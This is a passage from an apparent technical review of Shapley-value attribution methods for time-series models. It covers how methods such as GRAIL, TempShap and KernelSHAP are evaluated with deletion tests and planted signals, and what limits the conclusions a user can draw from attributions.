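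A small change in how concepts are defined can change the credit each one gets, even when the series, the model and the prediction stay the same. Suppose a model returns the average of a series that rises steadily from 0 to 10, and the background for each concept is zero. If the trend line starts at zero, the trend gets all the credit, 5, and the bias gets nothing. If we centre the line so that it averages zero, the bias gets 5 and the trend gets nothing.

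Trend and season are natural components for explaining a forecast. Kechris and colleagues used them to explain forecasts by TimesFM, a foundation model, for a series with an exponential trend and a seasonal cycle. One step ahead, the trend contributed 7.5 and the season −1.96, both close to the true values. Further ahead, the forecast error grew from 0.2 to 2.14. The trend's contribution was 21% off, compared with 5% for the season, so most of the error came from underestimating the trend. Computing Shapley values for these two components would require only four coalitions. But Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice of components can produce "clean-looking saliency maps that may be semantically misleading".

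### Features inside regions

C-SHAP shows what mattered but largely drops when. *GRAIL*, from October 2026, aims to show both by describing each region of a series with its own features. For a heartbeat, the regions are the waves that cardiologists already name, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the main chambers contract. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the series into regions, using expert labels if they exist.
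2. Describe each region by its level, slope, amount of fluctuation, and the height and position of its peak.
3. For each coalition, keep the values of the features that are present and draw the others from reference data, by default from normal cases.
4. Generate a curve for each region that matches these values and joins up with its surroundings, then query the model.
5. Divide the credit using Owen values.

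Owen values, which SHAPformer also uses, divide the credit between groups first and then within each group. This is the same as averaging only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. For player i in group B, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_H Σ_T w(|H|, m) × w(|T|, b) × [ v(H ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ T) ]

where H runs over every set of other complete groups, T runs over every set of other members of B, m is the number of groups and b is the number of players in B. The weight w(s, n) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n! is the one from Shapley's formula, used once between groups and once within the group.

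A group's total equals its Shapley value in a game whose players are whole groups. With ordinary Shapley values, the QRS complex could get more credit than another region just because we described it with more numbers.

In a test on 40 abnormal heartbeats that cardiologists recognise by the QRS complex, that region received the most credit in 31. For one beat, it contributed 5.70 to the log-odds, and 4.16 of that came from its raised level. A cardiologist can check this much more easily than a list of important milliseconds.

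### Testing GRAIL

The *GRAIL* paper compares the method with twelve others on six datasets. The score is the correlation between the attributions and how much the model's output changes when each part is removed. The test removes parts either by regenerating them, as GRAIL does, or by splicing in simpler replacements:

| Data | Regenerated: GRAIL | C-SHAP | KernelSHAP | Spliced: GRAIL | C-SHAP | KernelSHAP |
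|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.872 | −0.397 | −0.227 | −0.184 | 0.484 | 0.491 |
| Artificial, with extra variables | 0.921 | 0.401 | 0.149 | 0.219 | 0.217 | 0.385 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.402 | 0.478 |
| Thickened heart muscle | 0.657 | 0.437 | 0.462 | 0.535 | 0.295 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensor (FordA) | 0.864 | −0.023 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.231 | 0.405 |
| Semiconductor sensor | 0.542 | 0.000 | 0.090 | −0.079 | 0.048 | 0.152 |

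GRAIL beat all twelve methods on all six datasets when the test regenerated the removed parts, but KernelSHAP beat GRAIL on all six when the test used splicing. Each removal rule favours explainers that remove parts in a similar way, so the results don't establish a general winner. The comparison with C-SHAP is also awkward because the test scores regions, and C-SHAP's concepts have no position in the series.

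Adding patient data as players gives a more useful result. For a model that detects thickened heart muscle, age had a mean absolute attribution of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex and 0.24 for sex. Age ranked first for 62.5% of patients. Replacing age alone with a typical value changed the log-odds by 1.15 on average, which roughly agrees with its mean signed attribution of 1.27. A map over the heartbeat alone would not have shown this reliance on age.

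GRAIL's removal is not fully conditional, even though the curves it produces are realistic. When a whole region is absent, GRAIL takes that region's features from the reference data without considering the features of the other regions. Turning on the method's conditional option therefore left the regions' totals unchanged and affected only how credit was divided within a region.

GRAIL also depends on good regions. When it had to find the regions itself, its score on the heartbeat data fell from 0.828 to 0.496, below the scores of C-SHAP and KernelSHAP.

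The named features may also miss what the model uses. GRAIL gives each region an extra player for any detail that its named features leave out, so that the attributions add up. On the engine data, the named features received only 18% of the total attribution with the default generator, and about half with one that produces rougher curves. With the default settings, an engineer would therefore learn which regions mattered, but mostly not what about them mattered.

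## How are these attributions tested, and what do the tests show?

Researchers test attributions against the exact Shapley value, the model's behaviour, and the process that generated the data. An attribution can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Suppose two sensors record the level of the same river, and a flood-forecasting model uses only sensor A. With marginal removal, the exact Shapley values assign all the credit to A, so a sampling method that assigns 70% to A and 30% to B has estimated them incorrectly. The exact values describe the model correctly, but they would fail a test in which both sensors should receive credit because both carry the signal.

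### Comparing estimates with exact values

Estimation is the easiest part to check, because the model, players, removal rule and payoff fully determine the correct Shapley values. For example, TimeSHAP's attributions vary between runs on long histories, which is an estimation problem.

Zhao and colleagues made two checks of this kind on TempShap. In their small problem with 12 cells, the rankings by estimated and exact value had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation was 0.55 for ShapG, a shortcut that combines each cell only with its neighbours in a graph. Only two of the 12 cells carried any signal, so much of the disagreement may be about how to order cells with values close to zero.

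The other check used DLinear's predictions on real data, where the formula for linear forecasts gives the exact values. TempShap matched them on all three datasets. But the order of restoring cells makes no difference in a linear model, so the match shows that the code is correct but doesn't test how well sampling works for other models.

A related test changes the background set and compares the resulting attributions. Kim and Park drew ten background sets for one series from each of their four datasets. Their own method produced similar maps every time, WindowSHAP and TSHAP were fairly stable, and KernelSHAP changed the most. Some of this variation would remain even without estimation error, because the exact Shapley values also depend on the background. Methods with large players have an advantage on this test, because spreading one number over a block of cells smooths out small differences.

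### Deletion and insertion

To find out whether an attribution reflects the model, most researchers use a deletion test. Baer, Grau and colleagues used a typical version in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025):

1. Rank the time steps by attribution.
2. Replace the top 2% with values that should carry no information, such as zeros or noise, and query the model again.
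3. Replace the next 2%, and continue until half the series is gone, recording the predicted probability each time.
4. Start again with the original series and replace the lowest-ranked steps first.
5. Average the gap between the two curves.

The result is the degradation score,

score = (1/m) Σ [ p(i lowest removed) − p(i highest removed) ]

where m is the number of stages and p is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. A score near 1 means that the prediction collapses without the top-ranked steps and survives without the others. A score of 0 means that the ranking is no better than a random one.

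We can apply this to the toy model from the first section, 0.1 + 0.2·x3 + 0.6·x1·x3, whose attributions were 0.3, 0 and 0.5:

| Steps removed | Score, highest attribution first | Score, lowest attribution first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gaps after one, two and three removals are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which average to 0.33.

An insertion test starts from pure background, restores the highest-ranked parts first and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. In the toy model, the score goes from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, which is the last column of the table read from bottom to top. The scores match because restoring the top-ranked parts produces the same window as deleting all the others. If both tests use the same replacement values, insertion therefore adds no information to a deletion test that already runs in both orders.

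These tests use only the ranking of the attributions, so a good score is not evidence that their sizes are right. For example, removing one step at a time gave the toy model's steps attributions of 0.6, 0 and 0.8. These add up to far too much, but the ranking and the degradation score are the same.

Deletion also damages the series, so the prediction may fall because the model lost information it needed or simply because the input is strange.

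### Planted signals

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own data in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). Each series had 50 features and 50 time steps of random noise. They added 1 to some of the cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Because they knew how the noise was distributed, they could replace deleted cells with realistic values. They also knew which cells carried the signal, so they could measure precision (how much of the highlighted area was signal) and recall (how much of the signal the explainer highlighted).

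One study tested ten explainers on four types of network. Three of the explainers were based on Shapley values. One of these samples over random orders, and the other two, Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP, estimate the values from a network's internal calculations.

No explainer clearly outperformed the others, and many of their maps were little better than random ones. The explainers often found the right time steps but highlighted almost every feature at those steps, including features that contained only noise. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of explainer did. When the researchers gave the same data to a network designed for images, or rearranged the data table into a single long series, the maps became much clearer. They concluded that the explainers fail to separate the importance of a time step from the importance of a feature, but they could not explain exactly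 why.

The proposed remedy scores time steps and features separately. It masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. For the steps with a large effect, it then does the same for each feature and multiplies the two results. With simple gradients as the explainer, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. Deep SHAP without the remedy scored 0.344 and 0.288.

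The remedy has a weakness similar to that of TimeSHAP's rule for choosing cells. The published pseudocode masks a feature across the whole window, so if temperature matters only in the morning and wind only in the evening, multiplying the scores also highlights the evening temperature and the morning wind.

An explainer can describe the network correctly and still score low in this benchmark. In the larger patterns, more than 35% of the 2,500 cells carried the signal. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the average of 25 of these cells has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its sign would almost never be wrong. A network could classify nearly perfectly from those 25 cells, and an explainer that correctly highlighted only them would have very low recall. Ismail and colleagues recognised that a network might not need the whole signal, so they combined their measures with deletion.

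### InterpretTime

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues made this objection in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (2022). They also pointed out that a network can detect a constant shift from the average level, without learning anything about time. In their own artificial data, two of six features contain a short wave at a random position, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies sum to at least 60.

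Their evaluation method, InterpretTime, doesn't assume that the network uses the planted waves. It is a deletion test for networks that have already learned to cope with damaged series. Other researchers had retrained the network on damaged data after computing the attributions, but Turbé and colleagues object that the retrained network may rely on different parts of the input. InterpretTime does the damage during the original training instead:

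1. For each batch of training series, replace a random share of the values, between 0% and 80%, with random noise. The noise covers blocks of one to seven consecutive steps.
2. Explain the trained network's predictions and keep the cells with positive attributions.
3. Replace the top 5% of these cells with the same kind of noise, then the top 15%, the top 25% and so on.
4. At each stage, record the fall in the predicted probability as a share of its original value.
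5. Plot these falls against the share of all cells replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

A second measure combines this area with the result of deleting the lowest-ranked cells first.

The researchers compared six explainers on the artificial data, the FordA engine recordings and electrocardiograms. The table shows the area under the curve for four of them, where higher is better:

| Network | Data | Shapley sampling | Integrated gradients | Deep SHAP | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
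|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Artificial | 0.554 | 0.480 | 0.439 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| Recurrent | FordA | 0.380 | 0.364 | 0.296 | 0.207 | 0.181 |
| Recurrent | ECG | 0.348 | 0.326 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.088 |
| Convolutional | Artificial | 0.757 | 0.659 | 0.717 | 0.335 | 0.312 |
| Convolutional | FordA | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.487 | 0.247 | 0.214 |
| Convolutional | ECG | 0.341 | 0.313 | 0.465 | 0.025 | 0.047 |
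| Transformer | Artificial | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.800 | 0.362 | 0.407 |
| Transformer | FordA | 0.650 | 0.438 | 0.330 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Transformer | ECG | 0.619 | 0.581 | 0.539 | 0.150 | 0.156 |

Shapley sampling ranked first or tied for first in eight of the nine cases. On the measure that also includes the lowest-ranked cells, Deep SHAP did better for all three convolutional networks.

KernelSHAP did worse than a random ranking in four cases. It estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method, and the study used the same background for both, so the gap between them must come from how the values are estimated. Each artificial series has 3,000 cells, and KernelSHAP's regression needs a very large number of coalitions to estimate each cell's value reliably. When a comparison finds that "SHAP" performs badly on single time points, the researchers may have used KernelSHAP with too few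 samples.

Turbé and colleagues also tested the sizes of the attributions. They reasoned that if the top cells hold 30% of the positive attribution, deleting them should cause 30% of the total fall. No explainer's attributions fit this rule, and the researchers concluded that the attributions work better as a ranking than as percentages.

But exact Shapley values would fail this test too. In the toy model, step 3 gets 0.5 of the 0.8 to be explained, or 62.5%, but removing it eliminates all 0.8, because deletion measures its effect only in the full window. The percentages are correct as shares of credit, but they don't predict the effect of removing an input.

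InterpretTime requires the user to control the training, so it can't evaluate explanations of a finished black-box model that was not trained on damaged series. The training also matches the test only approximately, because it damages random blocks while the test may remove scattered cells.

### Scores that depend on the class

In their study of deletion tests, Baer and colleagues suspected that the replacement values might look like one of the classes. For example, a network that detects engine faults might classify a flat line as "no fault". Flattening the important part of a faulty recording would then change the prediction, but flattening a healthy recording would leave it at "no fault", however well the explainer had ranked the time steps.

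Efficiency means that Shapley attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the actual series and its score for the background. If the two scores are nearly equal, the attributions add up to almost zero, and deleting everything by replacing the whole series with the background barely changes the score.

The researchers tested two networks on four public datasets, with five explainers and a range of replacement values. One of the explainers was Gradient SHAP. They then subtracted half the difference between the class averages from the overall degradation score. For two classes of equal size, this leaves the lower of the two class averages, so we can work out the other one as well. These are the results for FordA with a network called InceptionTime and zeros as replacements:

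| Explainer | Overall score | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.149 | 0.000 | 0.298 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| Removing parts one at a time | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |

For one class, the test showed no difference between the highest- and lowest-ranked time steps. The replacement strategies with the best overall scores often had the largest gaps between classes.

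Changing the replacement value could also change the test's conclusion. On FordB, a similar engine dataset, the lower class's score for one-at-a-time removal was 0.039 with a replacement value of 0.5, 0.015 with 0 and −0.076 with −1.

These results could still mean that the explainers really are worse for one class. To find out, Baer, Grau and colleagues planted patterns in artificial data for a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). Each series was 150 time steps of noise with a level shift, pulse, wave or trend at a random position. The pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 in four datasets, and twice as long in the other four.

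They compared the degradation score with a measure of how well the attributions overlapped with the planted pattern. The overlap was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. The correlation between the two measures across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class.

The overlap and deletion tests can disagree sharply. For one network that classified waves by their strength, integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.170 for class 0 and 0.262 for class 1, but its degradation scores in the deletion test, with zeros as replacements, were 0.778 and −0.067. A researcher who ran only the deletion test would conclude that the explanations were excellent for class 0 and useless for class 1.

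Some of the mismatch may come from what the researchers counted as the correct answer. When classes differ in the length of a pattern, a short pattern belongs to class 0 partly because the steps after it are empty. The network may need to use those empty steps, but the overlap measure counts them as irrelevant. Similarly, Baer and colleagues suggest that explainers may highlight the edges of a level shift rather than its whole length, which would be reasonable if the network detects the edges.

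The follow-up didn't include a Shapley explainer. However, a deletion test uses only the ranking, so there is little reason to expect it to be more reliable when the ranking comes from Shapley values. It seems sensible to report scores for each class separately and repeat the test with several replacement values.

### Two copies of one signal

Removing one input at a time can miss information that several inputs share, as in the first section's example of two neighbouring readings. Zhao and colleagues measured how much credit goes missing, using eight features. Two were noisy copies of a hidden signal that determined the target, and the other six were noise. They defined the pair's joint value as the increase in squared error when both copies are removed from the full window, and calculated how much of it each method credited to the pair:

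| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Removing one cell at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

The figures in the last row varied so much between runs that the two methods are indistinguishable there.

A small example reproduces the 50%. Suppose the two copies and the target all equal 1, the background is 0, and the model returns the average of the copies. The squared error is 0 with both copies, 0.25 with one and 1 with neither. Removing either copy alone increases the error by 0.25, so one-at-a-time removal credits the two copies with a total of 0.5, although removing both increases the error by 1. The Shapley value averages over both orders in which the copies can be added. The first copy added reduces the error by 0.75 and the second reduces it by 0.25, so each copy receives 0.5 and together they receive the full 1.

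In this example, one-at-a-time removal misses half the credit because the payoff is the error. If we explained the prediction instead, removing either copy would lower it by 0.5, so one-at-a-time removal would also credit the full amount. For a model that needs only one copy, one-at-a-time removal fails with both payoffs.

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with whole features as players. With only eight players, they could calculate exact Shapley values, but the two copies together received 347% of their joint value. Both this percentage and the division of credit between the copies varied widely between runs.

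Exact values can exceed 100% because efficiency only fixes the total for all players. If the six noise features never affected the error, the pair would receive exactly its joint value, so the excess means that they affected the network's error in some coalitions. Zhao and colleagues point out that removing a feature's entire history while keeping its near-copy creates windows unlike anything in the training data. Marginal removal has this drawback even when the values are calculated exactly.

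### One ranking, two deletion tests

Zhao and colleagues also ran a deletion test on their nine forecasters of real data, training each three times for a total of 27 cases. They averaged each cell's attributions over 24 windows, then deleted cells from 24 other windows in order of average attribution, 10% at a time. The test therefore shows which cells matter on average, not whether the explanation of an individual forecast is right.

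At each stage, they measured the accuracy U on a scale where 1 is the full window and 0 is a window of averages. The final score is

score = Σ 0.8^(j−1) × (U before stage j − U after stage j)

so early losses of accuracy count most. They ran the test once with the training averages as replacements and once with conditional values, which they estimated from the remaining cells with a Gaussian model:

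| Ranking | Averages: median score | Averages: beats PAX-TS | Conditional: median score | Conditional: beats PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | 0.931 | 24 of 27 | 0.097 | 3 of 27 |
| TempShap, ignoring signs | 0.901 | 16 of 27 | 0.269 | 17 of 27 |
| Removing one cell at a time | 0.892 | 10 of 27 | 0.216 | 11 of 27 |
| PAX-TS | 0.902 | – | 0.212 | – |

With averages as replacements, TempShap also beat one-at-a-time removal in 26 cases. Two other ways of estimating the cells' Shapley values beat PAX-TS in 24 cases each, so the advantage over PAX-TS wasn't specific to TempShap's sampling method. With conditional replacements, TempShap beat one-at-a-time removal in only 11 cases.

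On the electricity transformer data, the conditional replacements were less accurate than simple averages in 22 of 72 checks. But TempShap still lost most of its comparisons with one-at-a-time removal after the researchers excluded that dataset, so inaccurate replacements there don't explain the reversal.

A made-up forecaster shows how the replacement rule can decide the winner. It returns

forecast = latest temperature + 0.5·wind

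The window also contains the previous temperature, which the model ignores but which has a correlation of 0.9 with the latest one. Wind is independent of both. All the readings are 1 and their averages are 0. With averages as the background, the Shapley values are 1 for the latest temperature, 0.5 for wind and 0 for the previous temperature. The table shows how far the forecast has fallen after each of the first two deletions:

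| Order of deletion | Averages | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Latest temperature, then wind | 1.0, then 1.5 | 0.1, then 0.6 |
| Wind, then latest temperature | 0.5, then 1.5 | 0.5, then 0.6 |

The Shapley ranking scores better when the test replaces deleted inputs with their averages. When the test uses values conditional on the remaining inputs, the latest temperature can be mostly recovered from the previous one, so deleting wind first scores better. The Shapley values are the same in both tests, and they correctly describe how the model responds to each input.

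An explainer that replaces removed values with averages learns how the model responds to windows partly filled with averages. A deletion test that also fills in averages uses the same kind of window. If the test uses a different replacement, the explainer has to predict the model's responses to windows it never queried. GRAIL's lead depended on the test's replacements in the same way.

TempShap also used the same payoff as the test, squared error, whereas PAX-TS never uses the true values. Deleting the helpful cells first leaves the harmful ones in place, which can make the forecast worse than one made from averages alone. This is how TempShap reached a score of 1.95 for DLinear on the Jena data, compared with 0.81 for PAX-TS. When TempShap's ranking ignored the signs of the attributions, it lost most of its advantage in tests that replaced deleted cells with averages.

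### Gradients and learned masks

Many explainers for neural networks don't use coalitions. Integrated gradients moves the input gradually from a reference to its actual value and adds up the network's sensitivity to each cell along the way. Gradient SHAP does something similar from several references. In the toy model, integrated gradients gives the Shapley values of 0.3, 0 and 0.5, but the two methods don't always agree. For x1²·x3, with both inputs equal to 1 and a reference of 0, integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley values are both 1/2.

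Other methods learn a mask that hides as much of the series as possible without changing the prediction. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, which proposes one such method, describes learned masks as more successful than adaptations of SHAP. Jang, Kim and Yang found in *TIMING* (2025) that the outcome of this comparison depends heavily on the test.

Jang and colleagues' main criticism is of tests that delete all the top-ranked cells at once. If one cell raises a probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, deleting both leaves the probability unchanged, so the cells appear unimportant. They instead delete the cells one by one and add up the absolute changes, which gives 0.6 in this example.

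They compared explainers on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, and on artificial data with a planted signal. The learned masks in the table are Extrmask and ContraLSP, and TIMING is their own variant of integrated gradients:

| Explainer | Sum of changes (higher is better) | Predictions unchanged after deleting 20% at once (lower is better) | Planted signal: precision | Planted signal: recall |
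|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.327 | 97.5% | 0.892 | 0.387 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.342 | 97.4% | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 93.2% | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 92.1% | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| TIMING | 0.366 | 97.5% | 0.926 | 0.434 |

The learned masks did better when the test deleted everything at once, and they found more of the planted signal. Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients did much better on the sum of changes. But on a second artificial dataset, Extrmask found almost none of the signal, with a recall of 0.012 compared with 0.315 for Gradient SHAP.

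How the attributions are sorted can matter more than which explainer is used. When Jang and colleagues deleted 10% of the cells at once, ranking integrated gradients by absolute value left 97.4% of predictions unchanged. Ranking the same attributions with their signs left 85.5% unchanged, a better result than Extrmask's 93.0%.

Gradient SHAP beat both learned masks on the sum of changes in all six real datasets (hospital, activity, industrial and household data). It was usually level with integrated gradients or slightly behind. But Jang and colleagues designed both this measure and the method that ranked first on it. They also acknowledge that an explainer could inflate its score by alternating between cells that raise and lower the prediction.

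InterpretTime gives the clearest evidence in favour of Shapley values over gradients, since Shapley sampling beat integrated gradients in all nine cases. Shapley sampling was also the most computationally demanding of the six explainers it tested. One pass through a 3,000-cell series takes 3,001 model queries, and reliable values may require many passes. Gradient methods are much faster (TIMING takes about 0.04 seconds per series), but they can't explain a black-box model.

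## What may a user conclude from an attribution?

Suppose an electricity forecast for tomorrow is 800 MW above its reference, and yesterday's load has an attribution of +500 MW. If the calculation is exact, restoring yesterday's load raises this model's forecast by 500 MW on average, for the chosen players and removal rule. A user cannot conclude from the attribution alone that yesterday's load causes tomorrow's demand, that a different reading would change the forecast, or that the forecast is reliable.

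### Causes in the world

Yesterday's load reading can influence a model's forecast without causing tomorrow's demand. For example, yesterday's load might have been high because of a heatwave that will continue tomorrow. If the grid operator had paid factories to use less power yesterday, the model would have received a lower reading and returned a lower forecast, but the heat would still keep air conditioners running tomorrow.

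A real cause can also receive a small attribution. Temperature received one in Chronos-2's load forecasts, partly because past load already reflects the weather. This small attribution is not an estimate of how much of the region's demand depends on temperature.

The difference matters most when someone plans to act on the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) gives the example of police and crime. Cities send more police to areas with more crime, so a model can use police numbers to predict crime. A large positive attribution for police would describe that model correctly, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that fewer police would mean less crime.

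Their review describes causal Shapley values as a partial remedy. Marginal removal changes only the number that the model receives. The causal version simulates a change in the quantity itself, including its effects on the other inputs. Suppose a tax cut raises disposable income by one unit, and a model forecasts consumer spending from income alone, adding one unit of spending for each unit of income. Marginal removal gives income all the credit. In the causal version, the tax cut raises the forecast by one unit when it enters first, because income rises with it. Averaging over both orders gives each input half the credit. If causes must enter before their effects, as in asymmetric Shapley values, the tax cut gets all the credit.

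These values require a causal graph, a diagram of which inputs affect which others, and an incorrect graph makes them wrong. They still explain the model's prediction, so a model that has learned to raise its crime forecast when police numbers rise will also do so in the causal calculation. To learn how police affect crime, a city needs evidence from outside the model, such as a trial that assigns extra patrols at random.

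### Changing an input

In the two-lag forecast from earlier, 0.6·latest + 0.3·previous, the latest value of 10 had an attribution of −1.2. A lower reading would have lowered the forecast, even though the attribution is negative. It is negative only because 10 is below the background of 12. For a linear model, dividing the attribution by the value's difference from the background gives the effect of a one-unit increase: −1.2 / −2 = 0.6.

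That correction fails for curved models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0, and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change to x would lower it, including the increase that the positive attribution might encourage.

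They also consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of 0. Every input then gets the same Shapley value, whatever its own value. If the inputs are 10 and 1, the output is 10 and each input gets 5. But increasing the first input by 1 raises the output by 1, while increasing the second by 1 raises it by 10.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in these examples is general.

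Two models forecast electricity demand from temperature alone, and both forecast 500 MW more at 20 degrees than at 10. Near 20 degrees, one forecast rises by 30 MW per degree and the other falls by 30 MW per degree. If the input is 20 degrees and the background is 10, efficiency requires that temperature receive an attribution of +500 MW in both models. A user therefore can't conclude from the attribution whether a slightly warmer day would raise the forecast.

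The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. One is efficiency, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness. The other is a form of additivity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

1. Some of the background values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
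2. The model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a different piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

Under these assumptions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the actual input, some model has both. Now take any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "the forecast rises" and "the forecast falls". Let a be the probability that the rule is right when the first is true, and b the probability that it is right when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

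a + b ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, so the attribution gives no guarantee beyond guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because the models that engineers train may not be the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. Then they changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted which way the output would move, or whether it would move much. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the datasets was a time series, so we don't know how often attributions for forecasting models fail in the same way.

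Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question and querying the model directly. If an effect is visible for at least a tenth of an input's possible values, testing 22 random values will reveal it more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several inputs change together. They calculate that checking ten inputs could take roughly 20,000 queries, even with a limit on how sharply the model's output can change.

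A planner with a specific question needs far fewer model runs than a Shapley explanation requires. To find out how the forecast would change if tomorrow were two degrees warmer, the planner can raise the temperature input by two degrees, adjust any inputs that depend on it, and run the model again. The result describes the change in the forecast, not in demand itself.

If the user doesn't know which change to try, a counterfactual explainer can search for a small change to the series that would alter the prediction. The survey *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026) warns that users may distrust the altered series if it is complex or unrealistic. It also notes that most research has focused on the algorithms rather than on whether people find the results useful.

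### Inputs with no credit

An attribution of zero looks like good evidence that the model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

An input can affect a forecast and still have a Shapley value of zero, because its effects can cancel out across coalitions. Suppose we explain an electricity demand forecast for a cold, windy day, using a warm, calm day as the reference. Wind alone lowers the forecast by 300 MW, because buildings need less cooling. Cold alone raises it by 500 MW. Cold and wind together raise it by 800 MW, because wind increases the need for heating. Wind therefore contributes −300 MW if it enters first and +300 MW if it enters second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Yet without the wind, the forecast for the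 cold day would be 300 MW lower.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a broader objection by showing that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant inputs and non-zero for irrelevant ones. The paper counts an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, Shapley values can give an irrelevant input more credit than a relevant one.

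This objection holds only if we accept that definition of relevance. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if either of two independent sensors is high, and each is high half the time. Sensor 1 is now high and sensor 2 is low. Sensor 1's reading guarantees the alarm, so sensor 2 is irrelevant by the definition above. But sensor 2's Shapley value is −0.125, because its low reading makes an alarm less likely when we don't know what sensor 1 shows. Both answers are reasonable, but an engineer can learn only from the first which reading was enough to set off the alarm.

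A better check is to vary the input over its realistic range in many different windows and look for any change in the output. One clear change disproves the claim that the model ignores the input. If nothing changes, the claim becomes more plausible, but the input might still matter in rare conditions. A non-zero attribution doesn't prove that the model uses the input, because conditional removal can give credit to an input that the model ignores.

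### What one number per player leaves out

The toy score from the first section was 0.1 + 0.2·x3 + 0.6·x1·x3. A different model, 0.1 + 0.3·x1 + 0.5·x3, has the same score, reference and attributions (0.3, 0 and 0.5). But removing step 1 lowers the score by 0.6 in the first model and by 0.3 in the second. The attributions don't show that steps 1 and 3 interact in the first model but not in the second.

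Shapley interaction values restore some of this information by giving a number to each pair of players. For players i and j, the value is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where S runs over every coalition without i and j. The second bracket measures how much more the two players add together than they add separately. To keep the total unchanged, we subtract half of each pair's value from the attributions of its two players.

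For wind and cold, the interaction is 800 + 300 − 500 + 0 = 600 MW. Subtracting half of it from each attribution leaves −300 MW for wind and +500 MW for cold. These values and the interaction show that wind lowers the forecast by itself but raises it in combination with cold. The original attributions of 0 and 800 MW did not show this.

Computing an interaction value for every pair of players produces many more numbers than computing one attribution per player. A window with 24 hourly players has 276 pairs, and the Jena window, with 336 cells, has 56,280. If the explainer has already evaluated every coalition, as in the seven-player Chronos-2 study, the interaction values need no further queries. If it samples coalitions instead, an interaction value usually takes more queries to estimate reliably than an ordinary attribution, because it depends on differences between four payoffs.

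Pairwise interactions also can't fully describe an effect that involves three steps. For the score x1·x2·x3, with all inputs at 1 and a background of 0, each pair of steps gets an interaction of 1/2. These add up to 3/2, so each step is assigned an individual effect of −1/6 only to bring the total down to 1. Adding a single step to an empty window doesn't change the score.

The removal rule also affects interactions. In the repeat-the-latest example, conditional removal gives the two readings an interaction of −0.9 because they carry much of the same information, even though the forecaster uses only one of them. A user who wants to know how the model combines its inputs can instead use marginal removal, or compare the predictions with neither input changed, each changed alone, and both changed.

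### Replies to the critics

One defence of attributions is that they explain something other than what the critics test. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, treat Shapley values as explaining why the model returned this output rather than its output for a chosen reference. On this reading, the +2 in the curved example is correct, because a person with x = 1 scores 2 more than average. The equal split between 10 and 1 is also defensible, because the product falls to zero if either input takes its average value.

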